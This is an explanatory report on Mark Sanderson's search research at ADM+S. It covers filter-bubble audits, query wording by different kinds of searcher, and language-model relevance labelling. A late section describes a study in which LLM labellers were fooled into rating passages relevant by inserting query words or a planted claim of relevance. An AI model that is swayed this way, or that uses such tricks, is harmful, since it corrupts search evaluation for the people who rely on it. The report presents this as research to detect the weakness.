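# Mark Sanderson at ADM+S: research on search, bias and accountability

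## Mark Sanderson's role at ADM+S and how search can be biased

Mark Sanderson is Professor of Information Retrieval at RMIT University in Melbourne. Information retrieval is the branch of computer science that studies how to find documents that answer a person's question, and its best-known product is the web search engine. Sanderson is also a chief investigator at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), an Australian centre that studies software that makes or shapes decisions about people's lives. This includes search engines, because they determine which few pages, out of millions, a person is likely to read. People send about eight billion queries a day to Google alone, according to the web page of *The Australian Search Experience 2.0*, an ADM+S project that Sanderson helps to lead.

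Sanderson took his doctorate at the University of Glasgow in 1997 and then taught at Sheffield. According to his RMIT University staff profile, he was the first researcher to show the value of snippets, the short extracts that search engines print under each link. In 2003 he co-founded imageCLEF, a yearly campaign in which research groups test their image search systems on shared tasks. He has spent much of his career on this kind of evaluation, working out how to tell whether one search system is better than another.

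His other post at RMIT is Dean of Research and Innovation for the STEM College, which covers science and engineering. RMIT University's *Is the Google search dead?* (2026), a short interview from May, still gives him both titles. ADM+S's undated profile, *Mark Sanderson*, instead lists him as director of an RMIT research platform, which looks like an older job.

In Australian research grants, a "chief investigator" is a senior researcher responsible for the work the grant funds. The Australian Research Council (ARC), a government funding body, pays its grants to organisations rather than individual researchers, as set out for an earlier round of centres in its *Funding Rules for schemes under the Linkage Program for the year 2017* (2015). Julian Thomas, also of RMIT, directs the centre, and Sanderson co-chairs the committee that oversees research training.

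### The centre and Sanderson's part in it

ADM+S began work on 28 August 2020, with RMIT as its host. Its 2025 annual report lists eight member universities (earlier documents list nine): RMIT, Queensland University of Technology (QUT), Monash, Swinburne, Melbourne, Queensland, Sydney and New South Wales. ADM+S researchers come from law, media studies and the social sciences as well as computing, and they focus on four areas: news and media, health, social services, and mobilities (mostly transport, energy and migration). Search falls under news and media.

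The centre studies Google but has also received money from Google Australia, one of its 20 partner organisations, according to a disclosure printed with *Google turns 25*, an article by Sanderson, Thomas and two colleagues that the Australian Computer Society republished. Google's contribution is probably small compared with the public funding, since all the partners together gave $640,000 in cash in 2025 and the ARC gave about $5.5 million.

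The sources give different end dates for the ARC funding. A 2021 project outline, ADM+S's *The Australian Search Experience Project*, gives the funding period as 2020 to 2026, while UNSW Sydney's *automated decision making and society* gives the end date as 2027. The later date fits better with the annual report, which describes a seven-year program; seven years from August 2020 is August 2027. ADM+S posted news as recently as 18 November 2026 and still named the ARC as its funder, though its plans for that year included keeping its research in use after the grant ends.

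Sanderson is one of several people behind the centre's work on search. Axel Bruns, a media researcher at QUT, led the first phase of the Australian Search Experience, in which volunteers let a browser plugin collect search results on their computers. The project page, ADM+S's *The Australian Search Experience*, lists three of Sanderson's RMIT colleagues among the researchers, but not Sanderson. He and Bruns jointly lead the second phase, which studies how differently people word their queries and the results each wording returns. Sanderson also co-authored experiments on queries and on the labels that researchers use to score search results, and was the lead author of a 2024 submission to the national regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC).

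He has also explained search to wider audiences. On 17 August 2023 he spoke at ADM+S's *The Web Search Revolution* (2023), a one-day symposium in Melbourne, where he and Thomas discussed the older search industry that web search replaced. As summarised in the centre's podcast series, *Automated Societies* (2022), they described companies that formed in the 1960s, sold expensive subscriptions and barely changed in three decades, until free, fast web search put them out of business. The two drew a parallel with generative AI. Sanderson was first author of the symposium report, published in SIGIR Forum's *December 2023* issue.

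*Google turns 25* (Sanderson, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) describes the old search industry. FT PROFILE, a database of British newspapers, cost £1.60 a minute in the 1990s. Users had to remember typed commands, and because it sorted articles by date, they had to find the relevant ones themselves. A modern search engine sorts by relevance, which is far more convenient, but the company running it now decides which articles are relevant, as the reader used to.

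### How a search engine works

Suppose someone in Melbourne is shocked by their electricity bill and types "why is my power bill so high" into a search engine. What happens next depends on four steps, and the searcher can't see the last one.

The person has to put the problem into words. Another person with the same bill might type "electricity bill doubled" or "energy tariff increase Victoria". Researchers call differently worded queries that express the same need for information query variants. The search engine has no direct access to that need, only to the words and perhaps a few facts about the person, such as a rough location. In his Tokyo talk *Three decades of web search, how goes the retrieval revolution?*, Sanderson (2023) identified this variability as one of the things his field had not examined enough.

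Sanderson told RMIT in 2026 that AI tools often turn a question into several web searches behind the scenes, and that the need to know the right keyword is ending. He may well be right, but the tool still has to start from whatever the person wrote.

Next the engine matches the query against its stored copy of the web and ranks what it finds. Sanderson demonstrated this step at an online seminar about Wikipedia and search, ADM+S's *Automating Wikimedia* (2022). (The transcript, ADM+S's *Automating Wikimedia* (2021), is almost certainly misdated, since Sanderson mentions being jet-lagged from a trip to Britain, and Australia's border was largely closed in May 2021.) He typed in the centre's name, and Google reported about 80 million documents containing his words, from which it had to choose ten.

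He explained that it combines many clues. Two strong ones are query words in a page's title and anchor text, the clickable words that other websites use when they link to the page. PageRank, Google's method of counting links, plays a very minor role by his account. When the centre's new website was ranking poorly, he advised Thomas to have partner organisations link to it, with the centre's name in the text of each link. Similarly, a regulator's guide titled "Why is my power bill so high?" should do well on our example query, and better still if hundreds of other sites link to it in those words.

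This ten-minute introduction for non-specialists leaves things out. For some years, search engines have also used neural networks to compare the meaning of a query with that of a page, so a page about "electricity costs" can match a query about a "power bill".

The engine then lays out a results page with a list of links and their snippets. Google may add an information box, which draws on its "knowledge graph", a store of facts extracted from Wikipedia and other sources it trusts. For some queries it also places an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the links. Layout matters because people treat these elements differently. Sanderson observed that he blames himself for a bad query when the list of links is poor, but that people blame Google when an information box is wrong. His favourite example was a box stating that a chicken has four legs, apparently because the system had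 treated "legs" as "limbs". In 2023 he and his co-authors worried that people would instead grow complacent about AI summaries and trust them blindly.

Finally, the engine's makers need a record of what a good result is so they can test and train the engine. The standard tool is a test collection, which consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of queries, and relevance labels. A relevance label is a score that a person or a language model gives for how well one document answers one query. On a scale from 0 to 3, the regulator's guide to high bills might get a 3, a news report on rising prices a 2, and an advertisement for solar panels a 0. If engine A returns them in that order and engine B returns them in reverse, A scores higher because the usual measures give more weight to the top of the list. The makers average the engine's scores over hundreds of queries to see whether a change to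 it has helped.

The labels can also serve as training examples for the ranking software, which adjusts itself until pages with high labels rise in the results. The labels then define quality for the engine as well as measuring it.

### Four things called bias

People who say that search is biased may mean different faults, and evidence about one is often little help in judging the others.

Perhaps the best known is personalisation, which means showing different results to people who type the same query, based on data the engine holds or infers about them. Some of this is useful. Households in Brisbane and Melbourne pay different power prices, so they should probably see different pages. Sanderson found a harmless case when he searched for himself in Britain and Google showed a screenwriter of the same name instead of the information box it shows about him in Australia. People worry that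 an engine will learn someone's politics and then return only pages that agree with them, creating a so-called filter bubble. The first phase of the Australian Search Experience looked for personalisation and found little beyond differences based on location.

A search engine can also serve some groups worse than others without any personalisation. Even if everyone who types the same words gets the same page, someone who doesn't know the word "tariff", or who is writing in a second language, will type different words from an energy analyst and may get worse results. Researchers need to measure whether this happens in practice, and to whom. A browser plugin that sends the same fixed query from every volunteer's computer can't detect it, which is much of the reason for a second phase focused on query wording.

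Errors in relevance labels are harder to notice because searchers never see the labels. Random errors, too generous on one page and too harsh on the next, tend to cancel out over many queries, but systematic errors don't, because they all push in the same direction. A labeller might, for example, give high marks to any page that repeats the words of the query. The solar advertisement would then get a 3 because it mentions "power bill" nine times, and an engine that promotes such pages would look better than it is. If the engine's makers then train it on those labels, everyone who uses it will see more advertisements.

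The sources shown can also have a political slant. Electricity prices are a party-political subject in Australia, with some commentators blaming renewable energy and others blaming gas prices and ageing coal plants. If the first page of results drew almost entirely on one camp, it would be slanted even if everyone in the country saw the same page. This is the hardest of the four to measure, because someone has to decide whether balance means equal space for each camp, space in proportion to the evidence, or something else. The query can also be slanted. Someone who searches for "renewables pushing up power bills" is more or less asking for pages that agree.

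Slant can also arise without partisan outlets. Heather Ford, a media researcher who spoke at the same seminar as Sanderson, had followed Google's information box on the 2011 Egyptian revolution for years. Such a box needs an end date, but giving a particular day in February sides with those who thought the revolution had succeeded, against those who were waiting for real change before they would call it a revolution.

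According to the page for the second phase of the Australian Search Experience, personalisation is minimal but partisanship is rife, and the page raises the question of whether search can really have no part in it. This is a fair reason to investigate but not evidence of a link, since partisanship has many other possible causes.

None of these questions can be settled unless someone outside the company can examine the system. Accountability in search means that outsiders can find out what a system does and make its operator answer for it. A small example from the seminar shows how uneven this can be. Google lets people claim the information box about themselves once they have proved who they are. Sanderson had done so and found the company very responsive. It usually replied to his corrections within a day or two, and it told him when it was refusing one. Ford was asking about corrections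 from everyone else, and nobody outside Google knows how many error reports from ordinary users it takes to change a fact in a box, or what rules the company uses to decide.

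## Whether Google shows different people different results

The term "filter bubble" comes from a 2011 book by Eli Pariser, an American internet activist. In a talk about it, he showed screenshots from two friends who had both searched Google for "Egypt" and received very different results. Two screenshots can't show how often this happens or why, so researchers need to compare the results that many people get for the same words at about the same time.

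Axel Bruns and his team asked real people to donate their search results, a method known as data donation. Some other researchers instead search from fake accounts with invented interests. Bruns (2021), in *Introducing the ADM+S Australian Search Experience Project*, credited the approach to AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit that had run a similar data donation study in 2017. He also mentioned that he had questioned the filter bubble in a recent book, so the project's later findings were more or less what he, as its leader, expected.

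### From a volunteer's browser to the researchers

A volunteer installed the plugin in a desktop version of Chrome, Firefox or Edge and answered a few demographic questions. Every four hours, if the browser was running, the plugin opened a new window and searched for a preset list of terms on Google Search, Google News, Google Video and YouTube. It then sent the first page of results for each term to a central database. The searches ran in the volunteer's own browser, so Google could use whatever it knew about that person, but the researchers never saw the person's search history.

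The plugin covered 48 topics over the year, from "COVID vaccines" and "Tokyo Olympics" to "who should I vote for in the federal election" (Nickels, 2022, *The Australian Search Experience to analyse over 350 million search results*).

At the launch, ADM+S asked for more than 3,000 volunteers and got about a third of that number. Published figures for the data they donated differ. The ADM+S project page lists over 350 million search results from more than 1,000 participants in 12 months. *Assessing Recommendation Diversity in Search Results* (Bruns, Angus and colleagues, 2025) reports 4.85 million donated results pages, containing nearly 42 million individual results, from nearly 1,000 people in 10 months.

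Neither source explains the gap, and two extra months can't account for a figure eight times as large. The 42 million results on 4.85 million pages work out to between eight and nine per page, about as many as an ordinary page of Google Search links holds, so the smaller count may cover Google Search alone and the larger one all four services. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why *Assessing the Personalisation of Australian Google News Results* (Bruns, Obeid and colleagues, 2022) reports nearly 375 million results by early November 2021, more than the centre's round figure for the whole year. Still, the findings depend much less on the total than on who the volunteers were and what the plugin searched for.

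### Scoring how alike two pages are

To compare the volunteers' results for each search term on each day, the researchers turned every donated page into a vector, which is a row of numbers, and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of vectors.

In the simplest version, every web page that anyone received gets its own column. A volunteer's row has a 1 in the column if the page was in their results and a 0 if it wasn't. For two rows A and B,

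cosine similarity = (sum of Aᵢ × Bᵢ) ÷ (√(sum of Aᵢ²) × √(sum of Bᵢ²))

If two people each get ten results and share nine of them, the score is 9 / (√10 × √10) = 0.90.

This version ignores order, but the Australian study's score depends on it, so a score of 1 means the same results in the same order. To illustrate with made-up weights, suppose the top result gets 10 points instead of 1, the next gets 9, and so on down to 1 for the last. Two lists that differ only in the bottom result then score 0.997, while two that differ only in the top result score 0.74, although both pairs share nine of their ten links. A score of 0.91 therefore doesn't translate directly into a number of shared links, but it does mean that the pages were very similar.

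Searches for "Scott Morrison", then Australia's prime minister, had an average score of 0.91 in October 2021. The score dropped on 15 October, when reports of a big press conference appeared among the background pages in a usually fairly static list. It dropped again for several days from 23 October, when Google temporarily showed fewer ordinary links to make room for information boxes. Neither drop was obviously related to who was searching. More than two thirds of all comparisons scored above 0.90.

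The exceptions were mostly local. A search for "vaccine" brought up vaccination centres near the searcher. Lockdown and quarantine rules also differed from state to state.

The evidence on YouTube is less clear. Bruns noted in October 2021 that the first few videos were much the same for everyone but results further down the page differed more, and he was reluctant to draw strong conclusions from this before further analysis. The findings for Google Search and Google News can't be assumed to apply to YouTube.

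### The same few outlets on Google News

Part of the team separately studied news, where a filter bubble would do most harm. In *Examining exposure diversity on Google News in Australia*, Meese, Obeid and colleagues (2024) sorted 20 keywords into Australian politics and global issues. They found no personalisation by demographics or geography, but they did find that a small group of websites dominated the first page. These included several major Australian news sites for Australian politics, while more of them were American and British for global issues.

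In a 2022 paper, Bruns and colleagues reported that the leading sources for "COVID" were the ABC (Australia's public broadcaster), the Australian edition of The Guardian, and CNN. They also grouped the volunteers by the party they supported. Google News mostly sent supporters of the conservative Coalition to The Guardian and the BBC, rather than to the conservative outlets that a filter bubble would be expected to favour. For "Critical Race Theory", a far more divisive phrase, the ranking of sources was nearly identical whichever party people preferred. These were raw, preliminary counts from volunteers who didn't match the population, but only a very unusual sample would hide a strong filter-bubble effect.

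*Google News and Machine Gatekeepers*, a small British study, also found little personalisation. Its 78 participants searched for four terms and reported the first five articles for each, and their results were very similar.

Search results can be the same for everyone and still be bad. Bruns, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Polarisation via Search?* that Sky News Australia appears often in Australian search results, although YouTube had suspended the channel in 2021 for spreading COVID misinformation. Detecting slant requires a different kind of study from a pairwise comparison. For example, in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) collected answers to about 4,360 election queries before the European and American votes of 2024.

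### How well the finding holds up

The German study that inspired the Australian one reached a similar conclusion. In *What did you see?*, Krafft, Gamer and Zweig (2018) analysed results from more than 1,500 people in the five weeks before the federal election of September 2017. The plugin searched for seven parties and nine politicians. When it searched for a politician, two randomly chosen donors had on average 7.2 to 8.1 links in common, out of about nine. When it searched for a party, they had 4.7 to 7.0 in common.

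Many of the unshared links in the party results were to the websites of local branches, which leaves less room for a filter bubble. German parties have hundreds of these branches, and Google was showing people the nearby ones. When the researchers removed links with a city in the address, the average number of unshared links for the Greens fell from 3.1 to 1.0. The figure for the CSU, which is based in Bavaria, only fell from 3.7 to 3.4, and the researchers thought the content of its results deserved a closer look.

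A few donors in Germany did get very different pages, apparently because they had set Google to another language. With English settings, a search for "CSU" can bring up Colorado State University.

An older American figure seems to point the other way. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, report that personalisation altered 11.7% of Google results. In 2012 and 2013, they recruited 200 Google users who agreed to let a web page run 80 searches in their browsers. Each time a user's browser sent a query, two new accounts with almost no history sent the same query at the same time. The two new accounts sometimes got different results from each other, because Google constantly runs small experiments on its rankings. The 11.7% is the difference between the real users' results and the new accounts' results, after subtracting the difference between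 the two new accounts.

About one result in nine was personalised in some way. For the most affected queries, which included chain stores such as Gap and Home Depot, most of the personalisation on Google came from location. The researchers then built test accounts that differed in one respect at a time. Logging in and the computer's location made a measurable difference to the results, but age, gender and browsing history did not.

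They controlled for noise better than the Australian comparison did. In the Australian figures, the gap between 0.91 and a perfect 1 includes ordinary fluctuation as well as personalisation, so it overstates personalisation. They also found that in 2012 a Google search affected the next one for about ten minutes, so that someone who looked up Hawaii and then a clothing chain was shown the chain's shops in Hawaii. If Google still did this in 2021, a plugin running dozens of identical searches in a row would have given all the volunteers the same recent history, which might have made their results more alike than usual.

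The most serious challenge comes from *Digital Gatekeeping* (Damião, Reis and colleagues, 2025), which audited searches about the Israel-Palestine conflict in spring 2024. The researchers used automated browsers, or bots, to search Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo through internet addresses in Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and New York. The bots typed the same queries, some about the war and some on unrelated topics, such as "how to tie a tie". The researchers built the bots' profiles in stages. They first varied only the location, then set the browser to the local language, and finally had each bot visit 20 news pages before it searched.

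Results differed more between countries than within them, and the gap was wider for queries about the war. Adding the local language widened it further, especially on Google. Adding browsing history widened it again, but this effect was statistically significant only on Google. If the effect holds up, it is awkward for Google, which ties personalised results to a Google account, because the bots had no accounts. A more innocent explanation is that the 20 pages were local news in the local language, so the visits may have given Google more information about the bot's location than about its simulated views. The researchers suspect that such short histories understate the effect on real people.

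These results are consistent with the Australian finding, which concerns people in one country, most of them presumably searching in English. They also undermine the idea that differences based on location are always harmless. Showing two Australians different clinics does no harm, but an Israeli and a Saudi who see different reports of the same war may form different ideas of what happened. Damião's team found that the leaning of the news articles varied with the bots' location, though ChatGPT and the human raters often disagreed about which way the articles leaned.

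The Australian study's volunteers chose themselves, and the ADM+S Centre acknowledged early on that they didn't represent the population and that some were dropping out. The researchers later adjusted for the demographic skew, but no adjustment can add people who would never install a university's plugin. The limited search terms are a bigger problem. Every term the plugin used ended up in the volunteer's own search history, so the team felt it couldn't ethically run searches for COVID conspiracies or anti-vaccination material. The list included a few contentious terms, such as "feminism", but most were generic.

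Bruns and colleagues now consider the idea that search technology creates filter bubbles thoroughly disproven. The evidence strongly supports this for short, generic queries on Google Search and Google News in 2021 and 2022. They add that people's own attitudes, and their skill at wording a query, can still lead them to very different information. That is plausible, but the first phase couldn't test it because the plugin ran queries worded by the researchers and didn't click on anything.

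### Changing the words instead of the person

The second phase, which Bruns leads with Sanderson, began in 2024 and reverses the method of the first. The researchers use people and generative AI to write many queries on one topic, from "are vaccines harmful?" to "how often should I get vaccinated?" A set of virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a server, sends these queries to the search engines at regular intervals. Each machine has a browsing history designed to look like that of a particular kind of person.

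This removes the ethical limit, since no volunteer ends up with conspiracy theories in their search history. But the searchers are no longer real people, and an invented history may contain too little to trigger any personalisation that exists. ADM+S plans to partly offset these weaknesses by studying how people from different demographic groups write their queries.

The researchers again compare results by cosine similarity, but now they want to know how quickly the scores fall as the wording of a query changes. They expect "Scott Morrison achievements" and "Scott Morrison legacy" to return similar pages, and "Scott Morrison failures" to return quite different ones. The 2025 abstract gives no scores to test these predictions against.

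Another part of the project studies the kind of search that the plugin had to avoid. In *Searching for the Truth?*, Kasianenko, Gardam and colleagues (2026) collected forum posts by people who believe in secret weather modification, such as "chemtrails", and used them to write long, conversational queries that ranged from mainstream phrasing to the believers' own. They then checked whether Google returned pages that promoted the conspiracy theory or debunked it. Their abstract, from a November 2025 conference, describes the design but gives no figures.

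### AI Overviews

Most of the second phase's published results so far concern Google's AI Overviews. Shir Weinbrand, a doctoral student at QUT, audited them in *A search changer*, a paper the centre summarised in May 2026. The audit covered more than 17,000 results pages for political and news searches in Australia between April and June 2025, on desktop and mobile. Nearly half had an AI Overview, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026). Google's stated policy is not to show them on news queries.

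Weinbrand catalogued the parts of an Overview, grouped the summaries by structure, and found that the type of query predicted the structure. Queries about political issues tended to get long, elaborate summaries, often without prominent in-text links to sources. Queries about political news or the political process tended to get shorter, plainer ones. The centre suggests that Google may be deliberately more careful with events that are still unfolding.

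Google sometimes displayed only a notice that no AI Overview was available, most often for searches about political figures and sensitive topics. The notice gives no reason, so users can't tell whether Google lacked reliable information, had a technical fault or decided not to answer.

Weinbrand concludes that the summaries are "neither uniform nor neutral". The reported findings support the claim about uniformity better than the claim about neutrality, because they show that the format depends on the query but don't measure whether the text favours a party or a point of view. The share of nearly half also depends on which queries were audited, so it shouldn't be taken as the share for political searches in general.

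In Germany, too, Google's policy was a poor guide to what people would see. AlgorithmWatch reports that Google claims not to show AI Overviews on news or political topics, but that the group's own searches for information about the German government easily produced them. In 2026 the group audited 4,480 election-related searches, using data access rights under the European Union's Digital Services Act. According to a short briefing by Renascence, the summaries appeared inconsistently, relied heavily on a narrow set of sources that included YouTube, and sometimes favoured one framing over another. The audit goes further than Weinbrand's because it covers what the summaries contain as well as how they look.

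In May 2026, after these audits, Google announced an overhaul in which some queries open an interactive AI interface instead of a list of links, according to the Pew Research Center's *Google announces changes to Search* (2026). The interface, AI Mode, can draw on a person's Gmail, photos and calendar to personalise its answers, according to an article quoted in beSpacific's *Google’s ‘New Era for AI Search’ May Threaten Democracy*. The Australian volunteers donated lists of links years before Google could write a separate answer for each of them, so their near-identical results are weak evidence about what two people would get from Google today.

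## How query wording and automated relevance labels affect who is served well

If Google gives nearly everyone the same results for the same words, the results people see depend largely on the words they choose. *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Alaofi, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024), a book chapter that Sanderson co-wrote, reports that when researchers gave many people the same information need and collected their queries, they got more than fifty wordings per need. Most test collections contain only one query per need, so a search engine's score on them shows how well it serves someone who would have typed that query.

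Marwah Alaofi, a research student at RMIT, worked with Sanderson and three others on *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM* (Alaofi, Ferro and colleagues, 2025), which examines what happens when query wording changes with the searcher. ADM+S didn't fund this work. The researchers credit a scholarship from Taibah University in Saudi Arabia, a project funded by the Italian research ministry, and a separate grant from the Australian Research Council.

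### One question, 18 kinds of searcher

The researchers started with 129 queries from two test collections, from the 2021 and 2022 rounds of TREC, an evaluation campaign run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both collections use the same 138 million short passages, some of which have human relevance labels from 0 to 3.

GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, then rewrote each of these "seed" queries to suit 18 profiles. Six profiles were personas, such as Emily the scientist and Noah the curious child. Eight were groups each defined by one trait: children, seniors, native and non-native English speakers, novices, experts, and people searching by mobile or by voice. The last four changed only the text, for example by misspelling words or shuffling their order. GPT-4 wrote three variants of each seed query for each profile, nearly 7,000 in total, with instructions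 to keep the meaning and write as that searcher would.

The researchers paid people to check a random 10% of the variants. Two annotators compared each one with its seed, and it passed only if both thought the meaning was the same. More than 90% passed for most profiles, but only 67% did for the child profile. Annotators also judged whether a variant sounded like its profile. All the voice queries passed this test, but only 62% of the non-native ones did, and guessing would have produced 44%. Since every annotator was a native English speaker, this second check measures what native speakers expect a non-native speaker to type.

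The team ran all the queries through 15 search systems. Some were older designs that match words, and others used neural networks to compare meanings. All were research systems, so the results don't directly measure Google or Bing.

New wordings retrieved new passages, and on average 41% of the top ten results in the 2021 collection and 48% in the 2022 collection had no human label. The team used GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, to label about 146,000 pairs of queries and passages. At first they showed it the seed query with each passage, but its labels then favoured results retrieved with that query, which would have made every other searcher look worse served than they were. So they replaced the seed query with a "backstory", a short description of what the person wanted to know.

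### NDCG@10 and the antibiotics example

The researchers scored each page of results with NDCG@10. It divides every result's relevance label by a number that grows with its position, adds up the top ten, and compares the total with the best one possible:

DCG@10 = rel₁/log₂(2) + rel₂/log₂(3) + … + rel₁₀/log₂(11)

NDCG@10 = DCG@10 ÷ DCG@10 of the ideal ranking

Take the power bill query again, and suppose that the regulator's guide (3) and the news report (2) are the only relevant pages in the collection. An engine that ranks the guide first, the report second and the solar advertisement (0) third gets 3/1 + 2/1.58 + 0 = 4.26. This is the ideal ranking, so its NDCG@10 is 1. The reverse order gets 0 + 2/1.58 + 3/2 = 2.76, and 2.76 ÷ 4.26 = 0.65. If the searcher's wording makes the engine miss the guide altogether and put the report second, the score drops to 0.30. (Another common version of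 the formula uses 2 to the power of the label, minus 1, in place of the label itself, which gives highly relevant pages even more weight.)

One of the seed queries was about antibiotics. The table shows the scores for some of its variants on two systems, BM25 and ANCE. BM25 is a classic formula that scores pages higher if they contain the query's words, especially rare ones, and ANCE is one of the neural systems.

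| Searcher | Query | BM25 | ANCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | What to do if antibiotics cause nausea | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Noah, the child | How can I feel better if medicine for sickness makes me throw up? | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Emily, the scientist | Coping strategies for nausea resulting from antibiotic use | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Non-native speaker | What should one do when antibiotics make feel sick | 0.07 | 0.13 |
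| Voice user | Please find solutions for dealing with nausea caused by antibiotic medication | 0.26 | 0.63 |

Noah doesn't know the words "antibiotics" and "nausea", and even ANCE, the neural system, gives his query less than a third of the seed's score. Educated wording doesn't always do better, since Emily's query scores zero with BM25, though ANCE finds her a good page. A single query is only an illustration.

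### Which profiles did worse

Over the whole 2022 set, the child, novice and non-native groups, as well as Noah, scored significantly lower than the seed queries. Experts, native speakers, seniors and mobile users scored higher than the seeds, and voice users scored about the same. The team relied mainly on the 2022 set because the 2021 collection seems to favour its own seed queries, as its builders had added passages that Bing associated with those queries.

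The gaps were much the same whichever system the team used. They ran an analysis of variance, which estimates how much of the variation in scores goes with each factor, and found that profile had a large effect. The combination of system and profile had hardly any, with an effect size of 0.010 for 2021 and 0.016 for 2022, where up to 0.06 counts as small and 0.14 or more as large. None of the 15 systems made up for the disadvantage. The researchers point out that none had been designed to, so a system built with different wordings in mind might do better.

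Changing the profile shifted the ranking of the systems somewhat. Average Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, ranged from 0.69 to 0.77. Fifteen systems make 105 pairs, so between 12 and 16 pairs swap order when the profile changes. Most of these pairs were close, and the team found no pair where one system was significantly better for one profile and significantly worse for another. A company that tests only with seed queries would therefore probably still choose a decent system, but it would not learn which users that system serves poorly.

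How far this applies to real people is less certain. The authors acknowledge that they checked whether annotators find the queries believable, not whether real children or non-native speakers write them. The study's design also produced some of the result, because GPT-4 had instructions to misspell words when writing as a child, and misspelling did more damage than any other textual change.

The conclusion that non-native speakers get worse results is too broad. Two of the personas, Ahmed and Antonio, are also non-native speakers, and both scored significantly higher than the seed queries. Ahmed is a journalist, so education may make up for language, or the description of the non-native group may have led GPT-4 to write clumsier English.

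The studies of real searchers that Alaofi's team reviewed give the general pattern some support. In these studies, children's queries were less effective than adults', and psychologists found more correct answers than novices did because they kept rewording their queries with terms from their field. The results for seniors fit less well. Older adults in one study took longer and added fewer keywords of their own, yet the simulated seniors' queries outperformed the seed queries.

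The researchers also applied one standard of relevance to everybody. A pharmacology paper that is perfect for Emily may be useless to Noah, and if so, he is served worse than the scores indicate. The 2024 chapter suggests that language models could label pages for different kinds of reader, but there is almost no human data to check such labels against. Alaofi and her co-authors also warn that using this method to model what groups of people search for could reinforce harmful stereotypes.

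In *Validating Search Query Simulations*, Kruff, Bernard and Schaer (2026) reviewed 24 papers on simulated queries and found no standard way to show that such queries resemble real ones. They also reused the 2025 dataset in their own analysis. They found that the usual measures of search quality, including NDCG, correlate so closely that adding more of them is a poor check. They recommend also comparing the queries themselves and their result lists. The most convincing test of the Australian study would be to collect queries from real children and non-native speakers and see whether the gaps remain.

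### Searching with several wordings at once

If one person's wording retrieves poor results, a search engine could try other wordings. Kun Ran, Alaofi, Sanderson and Damiano Spina tested a version of this in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2025), in which a language model generates variants of a query and the system combines their results. Alaofi and colleagues say the method improves results for the variants that perform poorly on a topic, and consider it very promising.

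Noah's query might bring up pages about food poisoning, but two variants of the query might contain the word "antibiotics". A page that ranks well for several variants is probably about what he meant, so the system moves it up the merged list.

This approach is limited because the model has to guess what the searcher meant. Breuer (2024), in *Data Fusion of Synthetic Query Variants With Generative Large Language Models*, found that merging results from model-generated queries significantly improved retrieval when the model also received a written description of the information need. Test collections often include such a description, but people don't type one into a search box. The model therefore has the least information about what people want when their queries are vaguest, which is when they need the most help.

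An RMIT and ADM+S team nevertheless built the method into a question-answering system it entered in a 2025 competition. In the prompts printed in *RMIT-ADM+S at the SIGIR 2025 LiveRAG Challenge* (2025), the team asked for variants that use synonyms, cover different aspects of the question, and range from broad to specific.

### When a language model marks the results

All of these scores depend on the relevance labels, most of which came from a language model in the 2025 study. Sanderson and three of the same colleagues had already tested how far such labels can be trusted in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues, 2024). The same Australian Research Council grant and Taibah scholarship supported that work, again with no money from the centre's grant.

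Researchers have good reasons to want to use models for relevance labelling. GPT-4 labelled the whole experimental set of 4,222 passages for $29.49, and Microsoft was already using GPT-4 labels to train Bing. Human labellers also get tired and change their standards partway through, which models don't.

The team gave the passages to nine models, all now old, from Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and OpenAI, using three prompts. Human judges at NIST had marked 33% of the passages as relevant, meaning a label of 2 or 3. The leading models marked between 31% and 84% as relevant, depending on the model and the prompt, and most of their figures were well above the human one.

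The usual way to check a model's labels is to measure how often they match human ones. Cohen's kappa does this while allowing for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa doesn't show whether a labeler's mistakes are mostly in one direction. GPT-4 with the simplest prompt called 53% of the passages relevant and was right about 56% of those. It was right about 92% of the passages it rejected. Out of 1,000 passages, it would wrongly accept about 233 and wrongly reject only 38. It matched the human judges 73% of the time, when chance would give 49%, so its kappa is about 0.47. Two older studies of agreement between human judges, on other collections, found kappas of 0.41 and 0.52. By this standard GPT-4 is as good as a person, although six out of every seven of its mistakes are wrongly accepted passages. Two people who were each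 a little careless, with mistakes in both directions, could get the same kappa.

The team noticed that many of the wrongly accepted passages contained words from the query but didn't answer it. To test whether these words caused the errors, they made passages of 100 random words and inserted the query at a random point. GPT-4 with the simplest prompt labelled about 26% of these as perfectly relevant. It made this error less often when the query's words were scattered through the passage, and also with the two longer prompts.

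They repeated the test with real passages that both NIST and the model had rejected. Adding the query to these passages changed the label more often than adding it to random words, but usually only from 0 to 1. Most models were vulnerable to these tests to some extent. GPT-4o was highly resistant, especially with random words, which is why the team chose it for the 2025 study. Some models also gave higher labels to passages containing a planted statement that they were relevant, though the larger models were mostly resistant.

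Models with higher agreement (kappa) tended to make fewer of these mistakes, but the correlation was only −0.68, so agreement accounts for less than half of the variation in how easily they were fooled. The team recommends testing for gullibility separately.

This bias could also affect who is served well. If a search engine learned from such labels to favour pages that repeat the query's words, someone who knew the right term would at least get pages that use it, while Noah would get pages about throwing up. Nobody has shown this happening in a commercial engine, but GPT-4o's early preference for results retrieved with the seed queries was a small example of the same problem.

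### Newer tests of the labels

Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms that models often mislabel in one direction, but the direction varies. *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) compared 42 sets of machine-made labels from a competition. Many sets ranked search systems in much the same order as human labels did, but they differed in how lenient they were. Such labels are therefore more reliable for choosing between two search engines than for measuring how good one engine is.

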